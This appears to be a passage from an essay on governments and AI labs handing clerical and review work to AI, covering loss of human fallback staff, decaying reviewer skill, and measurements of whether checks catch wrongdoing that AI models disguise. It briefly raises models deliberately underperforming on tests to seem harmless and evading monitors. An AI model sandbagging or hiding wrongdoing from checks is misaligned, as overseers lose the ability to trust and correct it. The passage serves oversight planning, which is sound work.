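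A rough calculation illustrates how quickly an office loses the ability to go back to human staff. Suppose the ministry replaces 36 of its 40 staff, and each year it loses a fifth of the former staff who could still return, because they retire, take other work or forget too much. About 12 would be left after five years and about four after ten. If each experienced clerk can train two newcomers in a year, the number of competent staff triples annually, so the ministry could refill the 36 posts in one year starting with 12 people, or in two years starting with four. After 20 years there would probably be nobody left, and the ministry would have to work from manuals that describe how the AI does the job.

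The ministry would still have to pay its bills during the rebuilding. Unless it had another system ready, it would have to either keep using AI staff it believed a captor controlled or stop paying suppliers.

The reviewers also lose their skill, but more slowly. At first, the remaining reviewers are former clerks, who know from experience that a supplier who rings twice about an invoice should be checked. Their successors will have spent their careers approving summaries. An office's staff list could therefore show the same number of reviewers for 15 years while their ability to notice problems steadily declined.

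An institution might suddenly have to stop using an AI system for reasons other than capture. Karanicolas gives the example of a court that finds an enforcement action unlawful because it relied on a faulty AI system, which could put years of similar actions in doubt. He recommends that agencies plan from the start how they will retire their AI systems. For the procurement office, that might mean paying a few people to keep processing some files by hand, even though this would look wasteful in any year the office didn't need it.

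### How to tell which order is unfolding

Two measurements would greatly help to distinguish the three orders. One is the share of files that no person reads in the original. The other is how often an institution's checks, human or automated, catch wrongdoing that the newest AI models have tried to disguise. Testers could measure this by asking each new model to rig 100 practice tenders and hide the rigging, then mixing them with honest tenders and putting them all through the institution's checks.

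| Order of events | Files that no person reads | Disguised files that the checks catch |
|---|---|---|
| Capability first | Few | Falling share |
| Automation first | Rising share | Steady share |
| Both together | Rising share | Falling share |

A model could do badly on the tests on purpose to seem harmless, so a steady catch rate would be weaker evidence than a falling one. The tests would also have to measure people and AI auditors separately. If the newest models could fool the AI auditors but not the clerks, the ministry would have a strong reason to keep its clerks longer.

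AI laboratories currently look closest to the bottom row. The share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic has risen steeply within a year, and the AI Security Institute finds that models are becoming harder to oversee. That finding is only a proxy for the second measurement, because it concerns monitoring in general rather than disguised tenders. Most governments are probably still near the top row, with people reading most of the files that matter, although the United States is losing some of those people for reasons other than automation.

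Laboratories have begun to publish figures of roughly this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. A ministry could report the first two for its own checking roles. Outsiders would need some way to verify the numbers, which they may not have even at the laboratories. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report on the company for commercial reasons, and White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators much the same access as its internal risk teams, which would be more useful than publishing another figure.

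Outsiders could learn very little from a lack of scandals, since a capable government may deal with its AI failures out of public view. Niu suggests examining the workflow instead. Warning signs would include evidence that is getting harder to trace, officials who see fewer options by the time they decide, and objections that no longer have any effect.

The ministry could also test whether it can still work without AI by switching off its AI staff for one week a year and having people run the office from the original files. A backlog would be normal. But if nobody could tell which invoices should be paid, the ministry would know that its remaining reviewers were no longer an independent check.
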